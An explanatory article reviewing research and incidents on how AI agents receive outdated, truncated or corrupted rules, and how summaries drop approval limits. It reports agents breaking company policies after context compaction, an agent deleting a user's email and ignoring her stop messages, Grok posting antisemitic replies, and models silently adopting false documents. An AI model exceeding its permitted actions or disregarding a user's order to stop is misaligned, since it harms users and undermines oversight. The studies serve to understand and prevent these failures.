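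Ahmed and colleagues then tried to keep outdated text from reaching the model. They stored one current and two outdated documents for each question and re-ranked the search results with a fixed formula:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 × replacement wording

Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the store to 1 for the newest, and the last term is 1 if the text explicitly states that one document replaces another. In tests of two models on law and medicine, re-ranking with correct dates lowered the share of flipped answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, but more than half the answers still flipped in every case. Re-ranking helped little or not at all when the documents had no dates, and it never picked the current document when the dates were wrong. The formula would also work poorly on the shop's policy if both versions came from the same year, because it measures recency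 in whole years.

The models in the study answered questions but took no actions. The documents were one-line recommendations, much shorter than a real policy. The main models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist outdated text better. But the measure may understate the problem for an ordinary company. It only works on questions a model can answer from memory, and no model learned this shop's refund period in training, so the agent has no correct answer of its own to compare with the old text.

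*HoH*, an earlier benchmark by Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), contains 96,124 questions generated from facts that changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia. Its search engine held both the old and the new articles. The models received the current date, the time of each article's last edit and an instruction to prefer the newest information. A right answer earned 1 point, an admission of not knowing 0, and a wrong answer −1. Llama-3.1-70B did best of three models, with 51.7% of the possible score.

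Even when the search found the current passage, also retrieving an outdated one lowered performance by at least 20%. When it found only outdated passages, the models did worse than with no useful passage at all, because they gave confident wrong answers where they would otherwise have said they were unsure. For the shop, a search that finds nothing may be safer than one that finds the 60-day rule, since an agent with no rule has a reason to ask someone. These models are also from 2024.

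### Amazon's old wiki page

The clearest public case of outdated text causing damage through an AI tool comes from Amazon, although the company disputes much of the reporting. In March 2026 its retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checkout, account information and prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), published in Fortune, summarises the Financial Times reporting that gave these details.

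In its public reply, Amazon connected only one incident with AI, in which an engineer followed advice that a tool had taken from an old wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems let a user's error spread further than they should have. The reply doesn't describe the wiki page or identify the incident, so the six-hour failure may have had nothing to do with that page.

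The Financial Times reported that an internal Amazon document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that this line disappeared before the meeting the document was prepared for. Amazon says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible, afterwards announced in a note "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site, but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

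Amazon is the only source for the account of the wiki, which reflects better on its AI tools than the newspaper's version does. The account is still plausible, because large companies have many old wiki pages and search has no good way to rank them below current ones. A human engineer made the final decision and could have checked how old the page was. If the tool had been an agent with permission to make the change itself, nobody would have had the chance to check.

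### Grok's old instructions

Old rules can also return without any search. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the night of 7 July to code that feeds the chatbot had brought in "a set of deprecated instructions", meaning ones that xAI had retired. They stayed live for 16 hours.

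The full text of xAI's thread, reposted under the title *groks instructies*, lists eleven instructions that the update added to Grok's input. Most were harmless, such as replying in the language of the post. xAI's engineers ran experiments and concluded that three of the instructions had led Grok to go along with extremist posts instead of refusing. The three were that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, that it should reflect the tone of the post, and that it should reply "just like a human".

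Grok received the old text along with the current text, much as the shop's agent would if a deleted sentence about opened items came back. xAI tests each new language model before connecting it to Grok, but this time the model had not changed, so those tests could not have caught the problem. xAI deleted the old instructions and then, to confirm the repair, ran the whole system on simulated versions of the posts that had triggered the problem.

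The old instructions may not have been the only cause. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had deliberately changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This new instruction may have pushed Grok the same way as the old ones. xAI blames the old lines based on its own experiments, but its statement gives the conclusions without the results.

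## Rules lost or altered when agents summarise and rewrite text

A rule can reach an agent complete and up to date and still change while the agent works. Agents shorten their own history when it gets too long, write notes for other agents and edit documents. The programs that run them also cut off long instruction files. After any of these steps, an agent may be reading a text in which the rule is missing or different.

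### Why a progress summary drops the approval rule

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that compaction usually starts when the history fills 90% to 95% of the model's context. The program around the model then requests a summary to replace the history. AWS's *Compaction* gives the default wording of this request for Claude models on Amazon's cloud service. The summary is meant to cover anything that would help the model continue, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc", but the request doesn't mention rules or prohibitions.

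After a morning of small refunds, the shop's agent might write: "I handled 40 refund requests, all under $100. I refused three because delivery was more than 30 days ago. The next customer wants $900 back for a camera delivered 12 days ago."

The summary is accurate, and the agent can continue working from it. It keeps the 30-day limit because the agent used that rule to refuse three customers, but it omits the approval rule, which the agent had not yet needed. When the agent reaches the camera request, it checks that 12 days is within the 30-day limit and pays without seeking approval.

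Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) give much the same explanation in *The Missing Boundary*. Progress is naturally a list of things done and things to do next, while many rules concern what must not happen, when to stop or who has to approve. Training may not correct this. *RECAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to compact their own context, points out that a reward for finishing the task guides any single summary only indirectly. The shop's summary, for example, would have earned the full reward if every later request had also been small.

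### Violations before and after compaction

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave nine tasks to seven models from different developers. Each task opens with a rule, continues with a long stretch of harmless work and ends with a request for something the rule forbids. The model answers with one tool call, and a program checks whether the call breaks the rule, for example by emailing someone outside the company. Chen ran each task three times per model, so each figure in the table below is based on 27 runs.

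| Model | Broke the rule, full history | Broke the rule, after compaction | Did the same with no rule given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0% | 59% | 37% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 41% | 56% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 30% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 4% | 63% |
| GLM-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| All seven | 0% | 30% | 47% |

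The models obeyed every rule they could see, but a single compaction raised violations to 30%. DeepSeek and Kimi had more violations after compaction than with no rule at all, by six runs and three runs respectively. Chen suggests that the summary makes the forbidden request look like ordinary unfinished work, but differences this small may be due to chance.

Five of the nine rules were company policies, such as a ban on purchases above $100. Compaction raised violations of these by 50 percentage points. The other four banned things that models' training often leads them to refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number, and violations of these rose by only 6 points. Training would not lead a model to apply a specific spending limit, such as this $100 or the shop's $500.

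Long sessions can make models less reliable even without compaction, so Chen checked for this with GLM-5.1. The model never broke a rule when it had a long, uncompressed history. It broke one in 60% of runs when it had a summary without the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back into the same summary.

The 30% is partly due to the tight word limits Chen set for the summaries. When 300 words were allowed, 88% of summaries kept the rule and 7% of runs broke it, compared with 23% and 28% when only 15 words were allowed. But a long job may involve several compactions, and violations reached 78% after four.

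The damage also depends on how the rule reached the agent. In a test with three models, compaction did not increase violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions and which some frameworks do not summarise. Violations rose by 33 points when the rule came from a tool and by 50 when it came from a user. The shop's agent is therefore safer from compaction if its developer pastes the refund policy into the system message than if the agent looks it up, although the developer can easily forget to update the pasted copy when the policy changes.

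According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code reloads the project's main rules file from disk after each compaction. But rules that apply only to certain folders are lost in the summary until the agent next opens a matching file.

### Notes from one agent to another

On a large job, one agent may brief another, which then knows only the rules the first included. In one of Chen's experiments, which comes close to this, one model wrote the summary and another acted on it, using the five company policies and 15 runs for each pair.

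| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM rarely broke a rule when it worked from its own summary, but it did so in about half its runs with summaries by DeepSeek or Claude. A company that tests an agent only on its own summaries therefore can't assume it will follow the rules when another agent briefs it. Chen concludes that the summariser drives the failure, but goes too far in ruling out the acting agent. When working from DeepSeek's summaries, DeepSeek broke a rule in 93% of runs and Claude in only 33%.

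### Whether the missing rule is the cause

Compaction shortens the context and may also remove a rule, and either change could make an agent behave worse. Ying and colleagues at Tencent designed experiments to separate the two effects. They gave five models simulated jobs in which there was always an acceptable way to proceed. They varied whether the agent could still see the limits on its authority and whether the forbidden action was possible.

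In the first 1,200 runs, agents that could take the forbidden action did so 55% of the time when the limits were missing and 9% when they were in view. Urgency had a smaller effect. Time pressure or a similar demand raised violations from 49% to 61% among runs where the limits were missing and the action was available.

The researchers then tested ten more jobs, all with added urgency. One was handling customer refunds, where agents were forbidden to transfer the money. Without the limits, agents took forbidden actions in 62% of 250 runs overall and in 48% of the 25 refund runs. When the researchers restored the limits and changed nothing else, agents committed no violations in another 250 runs.

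For four of these jobs, they also compared three versions of the context.

| What the agent could read | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| The full history | 0 of 100 |
| A summary that kept the limits | 0 of 100 |
| A summary that omitted the limits | 87 of 100 |

Agents with a summary that kept the limits behaved as well as agents with the full history, which is good evidence that losing the limits caused the harm, rather than shortening the text. But 87% is not a typical rate, because the researchers chose four jobs on which agents had already gone wrong at least 80% of the time. They also removed the limits on purpose, so their results show what happens after a summary loses a rule, but not how often ordinary summaries lose one.

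### How often summaries lose rules

Salle and colleagues measured how many rules were missing from summaries made during long programming jobs. In one job, the agent has to rebuild an existing program without its source code, under three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, even though the summarising prompt explicitly requested constraints that should persist. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

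The losses build up because the agent writes each summary from the previous one, so a rule dropped from one summary is missing from those that follow. If a summariser has an independent 90% chance of keeping a rule at each compaction, the rule has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten of them.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same on the jobs whether compaction happened early and often or late and rarely, so a company that checks only whether its agent finishes the work could miss the loss of rules. But the study doesn't show that missing rules led to cheating, because the cheating in these runs began before the first compaction.

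The same researchers used a language model to extract 269 instructions from 44 real sessions between programmers and a coding agent. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost only 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The researchers attribute the difference to the agent being able to recover instructions about what to build from the files it has already written. In the same way, the agent handling the shop's refunds could tell from the payment records which refunds it had paid, but not that a larger one needs approval.

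*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower figure, with the tested methods keeping an average of 17% of the instructions that limit how an agent may do its task. The main test was harsher, with a single instruction at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material, and most of the summarisers were open-weight models. GPT-5.4-mini, the better commercial model tested, kept between 7% and 98% depending on the material and the prompt. No single rate will fit every agent, but both studies found that instructions about how to work are among the most likely to be lost.

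Users can make an instruction a little more likely to survive compaction. In one test by Wang and colleagues, adding the words "This is an important constraint" raised the share of instructions kept from 9% to 22%. Repeating the instruction, stating it shortly before compaction and compacting a shorter history also helped. None of these made the summaries reliable, and storing such instructions separately worked far better.

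### The OpenClaw inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, posted that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer, had started deleting her email without permission (quoted in Willison, 2026). She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". These instructions had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one "was too huge and triggered compaction", and the agent lost the instruction to wait. Messages from her phone didn't stop it, so she ran to the computer.

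Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete emails. One command in Yue's screenshot targeted every email older than 15 February that was not on a keep list, so "entire" may be too strong. Yue's own explanation is that the agent lost an instruction. That could explain why it began deleting, but not why it continued after she had written "Do not do that" and "STOP OPENCLAW".

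Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could produce this kind of failure. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, a similar inbox and a similar instruction. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before compaction. After compaction, it received a message that prompted it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction.

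Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number to 13 sessions. The summary may be part of the reason it didn't fall to zero. In the session that the paper illustrates, the summary had omitted the rule and also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

Yue had used the agent on her test inbox for weeks without trouble, but that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so even a longer trial would not have shown what compaction would remove.

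### Rules files that exceed a size limit

Software can also remove a rule before the agent starts work, without involving a model. Coding agents read their standing rules from text files, and several products have limited how much they load. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes how its coding agent, Codex, reads the general rules first and then the rules for particular folders. By default, Codex stops adding files when the total reaches 32 KiB, roughly 5,000 English words. The folder rules are supposed to override the general ones, but they are the first to be lost because they load last.

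In *The AGENTS.md Bloat Problem*, Vaughan (2026) complained in March that Codex gave no warning when it cut off a long rules file. OpenAI's documentation does list truncated instructions as a known problem, and explains how to raise the limit and check which files Codex has loaded. GitHub's Copilot code review had a much lower limit, reading only the first 4,000 characters (about 650 words) of a rules file until GitHub (2026) removed the limit in June. OpenClaw also cuts long files, but it always adds a notice that some files are incomplete and that the agent should read them directly.

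Cutting off the end is a particularly bad way to shorten instructions. In *Control Under Compression*, Hou and Yang (2026) shortened nine sets of standing instructions, including a policy on when to escalate a refund, and tested them on three Qwen models. The agents succeeded in 93.8% of runs with the full text.

| Share of the text kept | End cut off | Rewritten by a language model | Whole sections selected |
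|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 55.4% | 92.7% | 92.4% |
| 50% | 22.1% | 37.8% | 67.9% |
| 35% | 16.6% | 19.9% | 47.0% |

A light rewrite did almost no harm, but success fell steeply once a rewrite had to cut half the text. This matters to developers who follow OpenAI's suggestion to have a model turn a policy into instructions for an agent. The figures cover more than broken policies, though. Nearly all the failures showed up as faulty tool calls or output that the software could not read, partly because the original texts also explained how to use the tools, and those explanations were shortened too.

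### Repeated edits to the policy document

A manager might ask an agent to reorganise the refund policy, split it by department or convert it to another format. Any error the agent makes goes into the file that other agents will read. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much damage such edits do. Its test, DELEGATE-52, was run on 19 models and uses real documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, recipes and computer code.

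Checking thousands of edits by hand would be very slow, so the researchers used pairs of instructions that undo each other. For example, a model first splits an account book into separate files by type of expense, and then merges them back into one file in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. Each instruction counts as one interaction, so a pair makes two, and a full test runs ten pairs in a row:

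score after *k* interactions = similarity between the original and the document after *k*/2 pairs

Each field has its own similarity measure, which depends on content. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg does not lower the score because the amount is the same, but changing it to 800 g lowers it sharply. A measure like this would also detect an extra zero in a refund limit.

After 20 interactions, the three best models were Gemini 3.1 Pro (80.9%), Claude Opus 4.6 (73.1%) and GPT-5.4 (71.5%). On average, they had corrupted about 25% of the content, compared with about 50% across all 19 models. Python code was the only field in which most models left the content nearly intact.

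Several things made the damage worse. The researchers examined them with OpenAI's models, and GPT-5.4 did best in each case:

- **Longer documents.** After 20 interactions, its score was 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000.
- **More edits.** In a longer test, its score fell to 58.7% after 100 interactions and was still falling.
- **Irrelevant files.** It scored 71.5% with related but unneeded documents in its context and 77.8% without them.
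- **Basic tools.** Being able to read and write files and run code lowered its score from 71.5% to 68.3%. The researchers attribute this partly to the extra text that a model has to read when it uses tools.

About 80% of the damage came from sudden large errors, in pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least ten points. Other edits left the document almost untouched, so a manager who finds the first few edits perfect has learned little about the next one. Weaker models mostly deleted content, which at least shortens the document. The best models mostly kept the content but got it wrong, and an error such as a wrong refund limit is harder to spot than a missing page.

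These results probably overstate the risk to a policy that managers change occasionally. Many of the edits restructure a whole document, whereas cutting the refund period from 60 days to 30 changes one number. The researchers found that small local edits were easier. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-4o, from November 2024, scored 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, released sixteen months later, scored 71.5%. Newer models are likely to do better still.

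An error in the policy file can also outlast the agent that made it. If the shop's agent saves its version over the original, every later copy will contain the mistake. If a manager then approves the file without noticing, the mistake becomes part of the authoritative text, and comparing an agent's copy with that text will no longer reveal it.

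## Why agents seldom notice that a rule is wrong

Experiments suggest that an agent that reads "Refunds over $5,000 must not be issued without a manager's approval" will rarely ask whether the limit is right. One reason is that agents treat the policy they receive as settled. If the approval sentence has been lost, the page contains nothing for the agent to question. Most corruptions also produce no error message. Researchers have studied these causes separately, and mostly with material other than corrupted policies, so some results apply to the shop's agent better than others.

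### Treating the policy as settled

PolicyBank (Choi et al.) distinguishes the *specified policy*, which is what the written rules allow and forbid, from the *required policy*, which is what the organisation needs. An agent can fail in two ways. In an *execution failure*, it breaks the written rules, perhaps because it chose the wrong tool or missed a relevant clause. In an *alignment failure*, it violates the required policy by following the written rules.

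To study alignment failures, the researchers needed policies that were known to be wrong. They found some in τ-bench, a popular test in which agents serve the simulated customers of an airline and a shop. Earlier audits had found tasks where the answer key contradicts the policy document. The usual remedy is to correct the key, but Choi and colleagues kept both. They treated the document as the specified policy and the key as the required one, which gave them four gaps:

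- The airline compensates customers for a delay if they also want to change or cancel the booking. The key compensates eligible customers whether they want to or not.
- Travel insurance refunds cancellations for health or weather reasons. The key accepts any reason the customer gives.
- Customers may not change their destination. The key lets them switch between airports that serve the same city.
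- The shop exchanges an item only for a different version of the same product. The key lets a customer whose chair arrived broken have an identical one.

Ten of the original tasks depended on these gaps. The researchers wrote three variants of each, 30 in all, and placed them directly after the original so that an agent could apply what it had just learned.

| Model and business | Original tasks | Gap tasks, no memory | Gap tasks, best existing memory method | Gap tasks, PolicyBank |
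|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, airline | 66% | 1% | 23% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, airline | 62% | 30% | 45% | 72% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, shop | 82% | 31% | 64% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, shop | 87% | 47% | 45% | 78% |

Two of the existing memory methods save only what worked on earlier tasks, and with them Gemini's success rate on the airline gaps was 1% to 2%. A third, ReasoningBank, also draws lessons from failures and had the best result of the three in every row. Choi and colleagues describe the existing methods' success as "near-zero", which is true only of the first two with Gemini on airline tasks.

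PolicyBank adds a second model that reviews each finished task along with a developer's feedback, then rewrites the agent's notes on when each action is allowed. The feedback states what the agent should have done, for example that compensation was due even though the customer didn't want to change the flight. With Gemini on the airline tasks, this raised success from 1% to 74%. Success reached 90% when a person wrote out the correct rule, so PolicyBank achieved 82% of that improvement. PolicyBank needed to be told the right answer to correct the rule reliably. When the developer reported only a pass or a fail, success was 31%, and the agent never got the same gap task right in all four attempts.

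The low scores without memory are weak evidence that agents overlook errors they could have seen. The researchers picked tasks that four leading models, including the two in the table, kept failing. To succeed, an agent also had to break a clear written rule with no hint that the airline meant something else. A careful employee would have refused the insurance refund too. The test measures whether the agent finished the task as the answer key required, not whether it expressed any doubt.

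These are drafting gaps, but learning from success causes the same problem with copying errors. If the shop's agent has paid forty refunds under an outdated 60-day rule, its memory contains forty apparent successes, and each makes the old rule look better established. Agents need outside information in both cases.

The remedy is less suited to corrupted copies. An agent can sensibly learn a policy from feedback when the written one is badly drafted, because no correct text exists, but a corrupted copy has a correct original that somebody can restore. An agent that learns to work around the wrong sentence leaves it in place for every other agent that reads the file. The written policy was also too strict in all four gaps, whereas most of the shop's corruptions make its agent too lenient, so it gets fewer complaints to learn from.

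*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) measured deference more directly, using facts instead of policies. It put one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. These figures are less surprising given that the models could answer only about half the questions unaided. But even on the third of the questions with the best-known subjects, all three models followed the false sentence at least 97% of the time.

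Models deferred less when they had already answered the question themselves. When Claude was then shown the false sentence as a new source that disagreed, it switched its answer 72% of the time on the best-known subjects and 95% on the least known. GPT-5.5 behaved almost identically, while Gemini switched about 95% of the time on both. The three models followed the document far less often, only 6% to 12% of the time, when Jeripity Venkata warned them that it might contain errors and asked them to rely on their own knowledge.

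So models can resist a false text, but they don't by default. The warning would do little for the shop, though, because models have no independent knowledge of its refund limit.

### Missing text leaves nothing to question

A model that reads a wrong limit can see the number, but if the whole approval sentence is gone, the model has to notice that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this under easy conditions. Each model received an original document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and was asked to list what was missing. The 4,302 documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and proposed changes to computer code.

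The score, called F1, combines two measures. Precision (*P*) is the share of the lines the model listed that really were missing, and recall (*R*) is the share of the missing lines that it listed:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A model that lists the entire poem finds every missing line, so its recall is perfect. But only a tenth of the lines it lists are missing, so its F1 is about 18 out of 100.

The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 69.6. Both could reason before answering. Code was the hardest material, and no model scored above 40 on it. A simple program that compares two files line by line would get everything right.

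The same models were good at spotting additions. When the researchers inserted lines from *Harry Potter* instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86 on code, so document length and the number of changes can't explain the poor results with deletions.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is *attention*, the mechanism that determines which parts of its input a language model uses for each word it produces. Attention can pick out an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no position in the text to pick out. To test this, they put the marker "<missing line>" wherever they had removed something.

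| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 → 87.4 | 91.4 → 97.7 | 35.7 → 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 → 50.4 | 45.0 → 59.2 | 31.3 → 46.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 → 60.7 | 58.7 → 78.9 | 29.0 → 46.8 |

The table gives F1 scores without the marker and then with it. Every score rose, some by more than half. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the marker also shows where each gap is and how many there are, which would help any reader. For the shop, a parser or summariser that leaves a visible note where it dropped something makes the loss easier to find.

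Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, possibly because several deletions in a row are easier to reconstruct than single ones scattered through the text. This is particularly discouraging for policies because a corrupted handbook will often lack just one sentence.

The models date from 2025, and current ones probably score higher. But omissions are much easier to spot in the test than in an agent's work, because the test includes the original for comparison and a statement that something is missing. The shop's agent has only the copy and no reason to suspect a gap. Fu and colleagues warn that a model that solved their test might still miss omissions elsewhere.

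A study of medical notes removes one of these advantages. AI scribes are programs that draft a doctor's note from a recording of the consultation. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second model, the judge, could find errors in such notes. The judge reads the transcript and the note, but has no correct note to compare it with. Fox and colleagues report that their companion study, *One note in three* (2026), confirmed at least one failure in 31.3% of 565 notes from three commercial scribes. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

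For the test itself, they paired correct notes with versions containing a single error. In 293 pairs the faulty note lacked a fact, and in 202 it contained something added or altered. The judge rated each note without seeing its partner, and the researchers then calculated:

score = share of pairs in which the faulty note got the lower rating + half the share of ties

A judge that cannot tell the notes apart scores 0.5. Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on missing ones. The results were worse when the judge had to decide about one note at a time, as it would in real use. Two versions flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with a missing fact, but also 32% of the correct ones. The best version that kept false alarms below 10% flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the correct ones, a difference small enough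 to be due to chance.

Leftover traces of the missing fact did not help the judge. Its best version scored 0.61 when a fragment of the fact survived elsewhere in the note, compared with 0.69 when the fact was gone completely. This result suggests that a stray mention of "the approval form" could make the shop's policy look complete, rather than alerting a reader that the policy had lost its approval rule.

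Fox and colleagues then tried different wording, repeated votes and automatic prompt improvement, but none of these made the judge usable. They got better results from two methods that replace the question "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions about whether a particular fact is there. In the first, a model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checks the note for each one. This caught 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. The second, a single long prompt that followed the same procedure and gave the model room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

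The results were weak partly because the eight versions had no room to reason. A judge from another model family, which could not run without reasoning, flagged 19% to 21% of the notes with missing facts and at most 4% of correct ones. Missing facts were still much harder for it to detect than wrong ones. People may not have more trouble with omissions than with other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study of a different task, in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether or not they were omissions.

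Listing the facts first works only if the checker has a source to list them from. The judge had the transcript, but the shop's agent would have to imagine which rules a refund policy ought to contain. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports an experiment closer to the agent's situation. Models reviewed lists of acceptable answers with two entries missing and had to think of the missing entries themselves. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, found them 10% to 15% of the time, though they readily suggested additions, about one per list even when the list was complete. A much stronger model seemed to do better, but the paper attributes this to a greater tendency to add entries rather than a better ability to find the missing ones.

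### Errors that arrive without a warning

When the shop's agent looks up the refund policy, it gets an error message if the search system is down, but not if the search returns last year's policy. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared how agents respond to these two kinds of fault.

The study ran six models through 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, for a total of 1,920 trials. In most trials, one tool call went wrong partway through. Three of the four kinds of fault produced an explicit error message. In the fourth, the tool returned a result in the right format with the wrong content: a number changed by 20% to 60%, an item missing from a list, or a different value in a field. Another model read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

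| What the tool did | Trials analysed | Agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Worked normally | 306 | 26.8% |
| Timed out | 379 | 91.6% |
| Was no longer available | 273 | 91.2% |
| Rejected the call because an input had a new name | 284 | 91.2% |
| Returned a wrong result with no error | 374 | 58.8% |

The three explicit faults require quite different responses, yet agents noticed them almost equally often. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message more than to the content of the result. The 58.8% figure may overstate how often agents noticed wrong results, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials where the tool had worked normally.

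Agents could catch a silent fault in a tool result when the result clashed with something else they knew, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold. A corrupted policy often doesn't contradict anything else the agent knows. A $5,000 limit or a 60-day refund period may be consistent with the rest of the shop's records, so agents could well detect corrupted rules less often than corrupted tool results.

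The consequences of a wrong rule may also be worse. The silent faults had little effect on task outcomes, apparently because agents often only read the wrong value and reported it. But a refund agent that reads the wrong limit then issues refunds based on it.

More reasoning did not help agents notice faults. The six models formed three pairs, each with a standard model and a version that reasons at length before it acts. The reasoning versions noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but they recovered no more often. This result is surprising and needs repeating with more models. Only the Qwen pair differed clearly in both noticing faults and changing actions, and one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

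Telling an agent to be careful may not fix the problem. Kraishan added an instruction for one pair of models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. Their detection of silent faults went from 60.6% to 59.6%. This was only one instruction tested on two models, so other instructions or models might give different results.

### When models do resist what they read

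Some evidence, however, shows that models do reject a text if it differs enough from what they learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) was an early demonstration. It collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and recent news, each with a document that answered it, and then altered the answer in the document by varying amounts. For example, it multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10.

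When a model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 61% of the time and that year's Claude Opus 31%. The further the altered answer was from the truth, the less often models adopted it. In one example, a reference work gave 30 mg as the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, while GPT-4o's own answer was 20 mg. GPT-4o answered 45 mg when the document's figure was changed to 45 mg, but kept its own answer when the figure was changed to 300 mg.

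A model may therefore notice an extra zero on a drug dose. The extra zero in the shop's refund limit is an error of the same size, but a $5,000 limit isn't absurd the way a tenfold dose is. Wu and colleagues also found that models deferred more to the document when they were less confident in their own answers, which suggests they may be especially likely to accept errors in private rules.

A later paper, *Task Matters* (2025), also distinguishes plausible from implausible errors, counting a claim as plausible if it fits common knowledge and basic logic. According to Jeripity Venkata's summary, GPT-5.2's accuracy on questions about its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when a plausible text contradicted that knowledge. Jeripity Venkata found a far smaller effect with GPT-5.5 after asking it to ignore a single false sentence. The models differ, but a well-written passage may also be harder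 to dismiss than one bare claim.

*Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026), the most recent study, also covers whether models tell anyone about the conflict. The researchers started with 86 questions in health, psychology and economics that all five of their models could reliably answer. For each question, a language model wrote documents arguing for a wrong answer, in styles from a social media post to a scientific article. The researchers then asked the five models to do a task based on the document, such as drafting a leaflet, and did not mention that the document might be wrong.

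The models almost always pointed out the conflict when the documents were least plausible, but did so only about a quarter of the time when they were most plausible. All five models showed this decline, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models also became more willing to do the work as plausibility rose, but nearly all of that change came from Sonnet, which often refused when a document was clearly wrong.

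The models themselves rated how plausible the documents were. This makes the relationship partly circular, because a model is unlikely to flag a document that models rate as plausible. But a model's rating may matter more than an expert's for predicting what an agent will miss.

In a multiple-choice version of the test, Luo and colleagues found that models went wrong in two ways. Usually the model adopted the document's answer and gave no sign of noticing a conflict, which they call *silent adoption*. Sometimes it pointed out the conflict and adopted the wrong answer anyway. Gemini and the two open-weight models also mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user. An agent may therefore have noticed a problem with a rule even if its final message doesn't mention one.

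### Why plausible errors are the dangerous ones

If agents catch absurd rules and miss plausible ones, most of the errors that reach customers will come from plausible rules. Suppose half of 100 corrupted copies are absurd and half are plausible, and agents flag 95% of the absurd ones and 25% of the plausible ones, roughly the extremes that Luo and colleagues observed. The agents would then carry out 2 or 3 absurd rules and 37 or 38 plausible ones, so about 94% of the corrupted rules they acted on would be plausible.

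The real mix may be even less favourable, since outdated documents and parsers built on language models both tend to produce text that looks right. The flag rate for the shop's private refund limit is also probably below 25%, because the models that Luo and colleagues tested already had the right answers.

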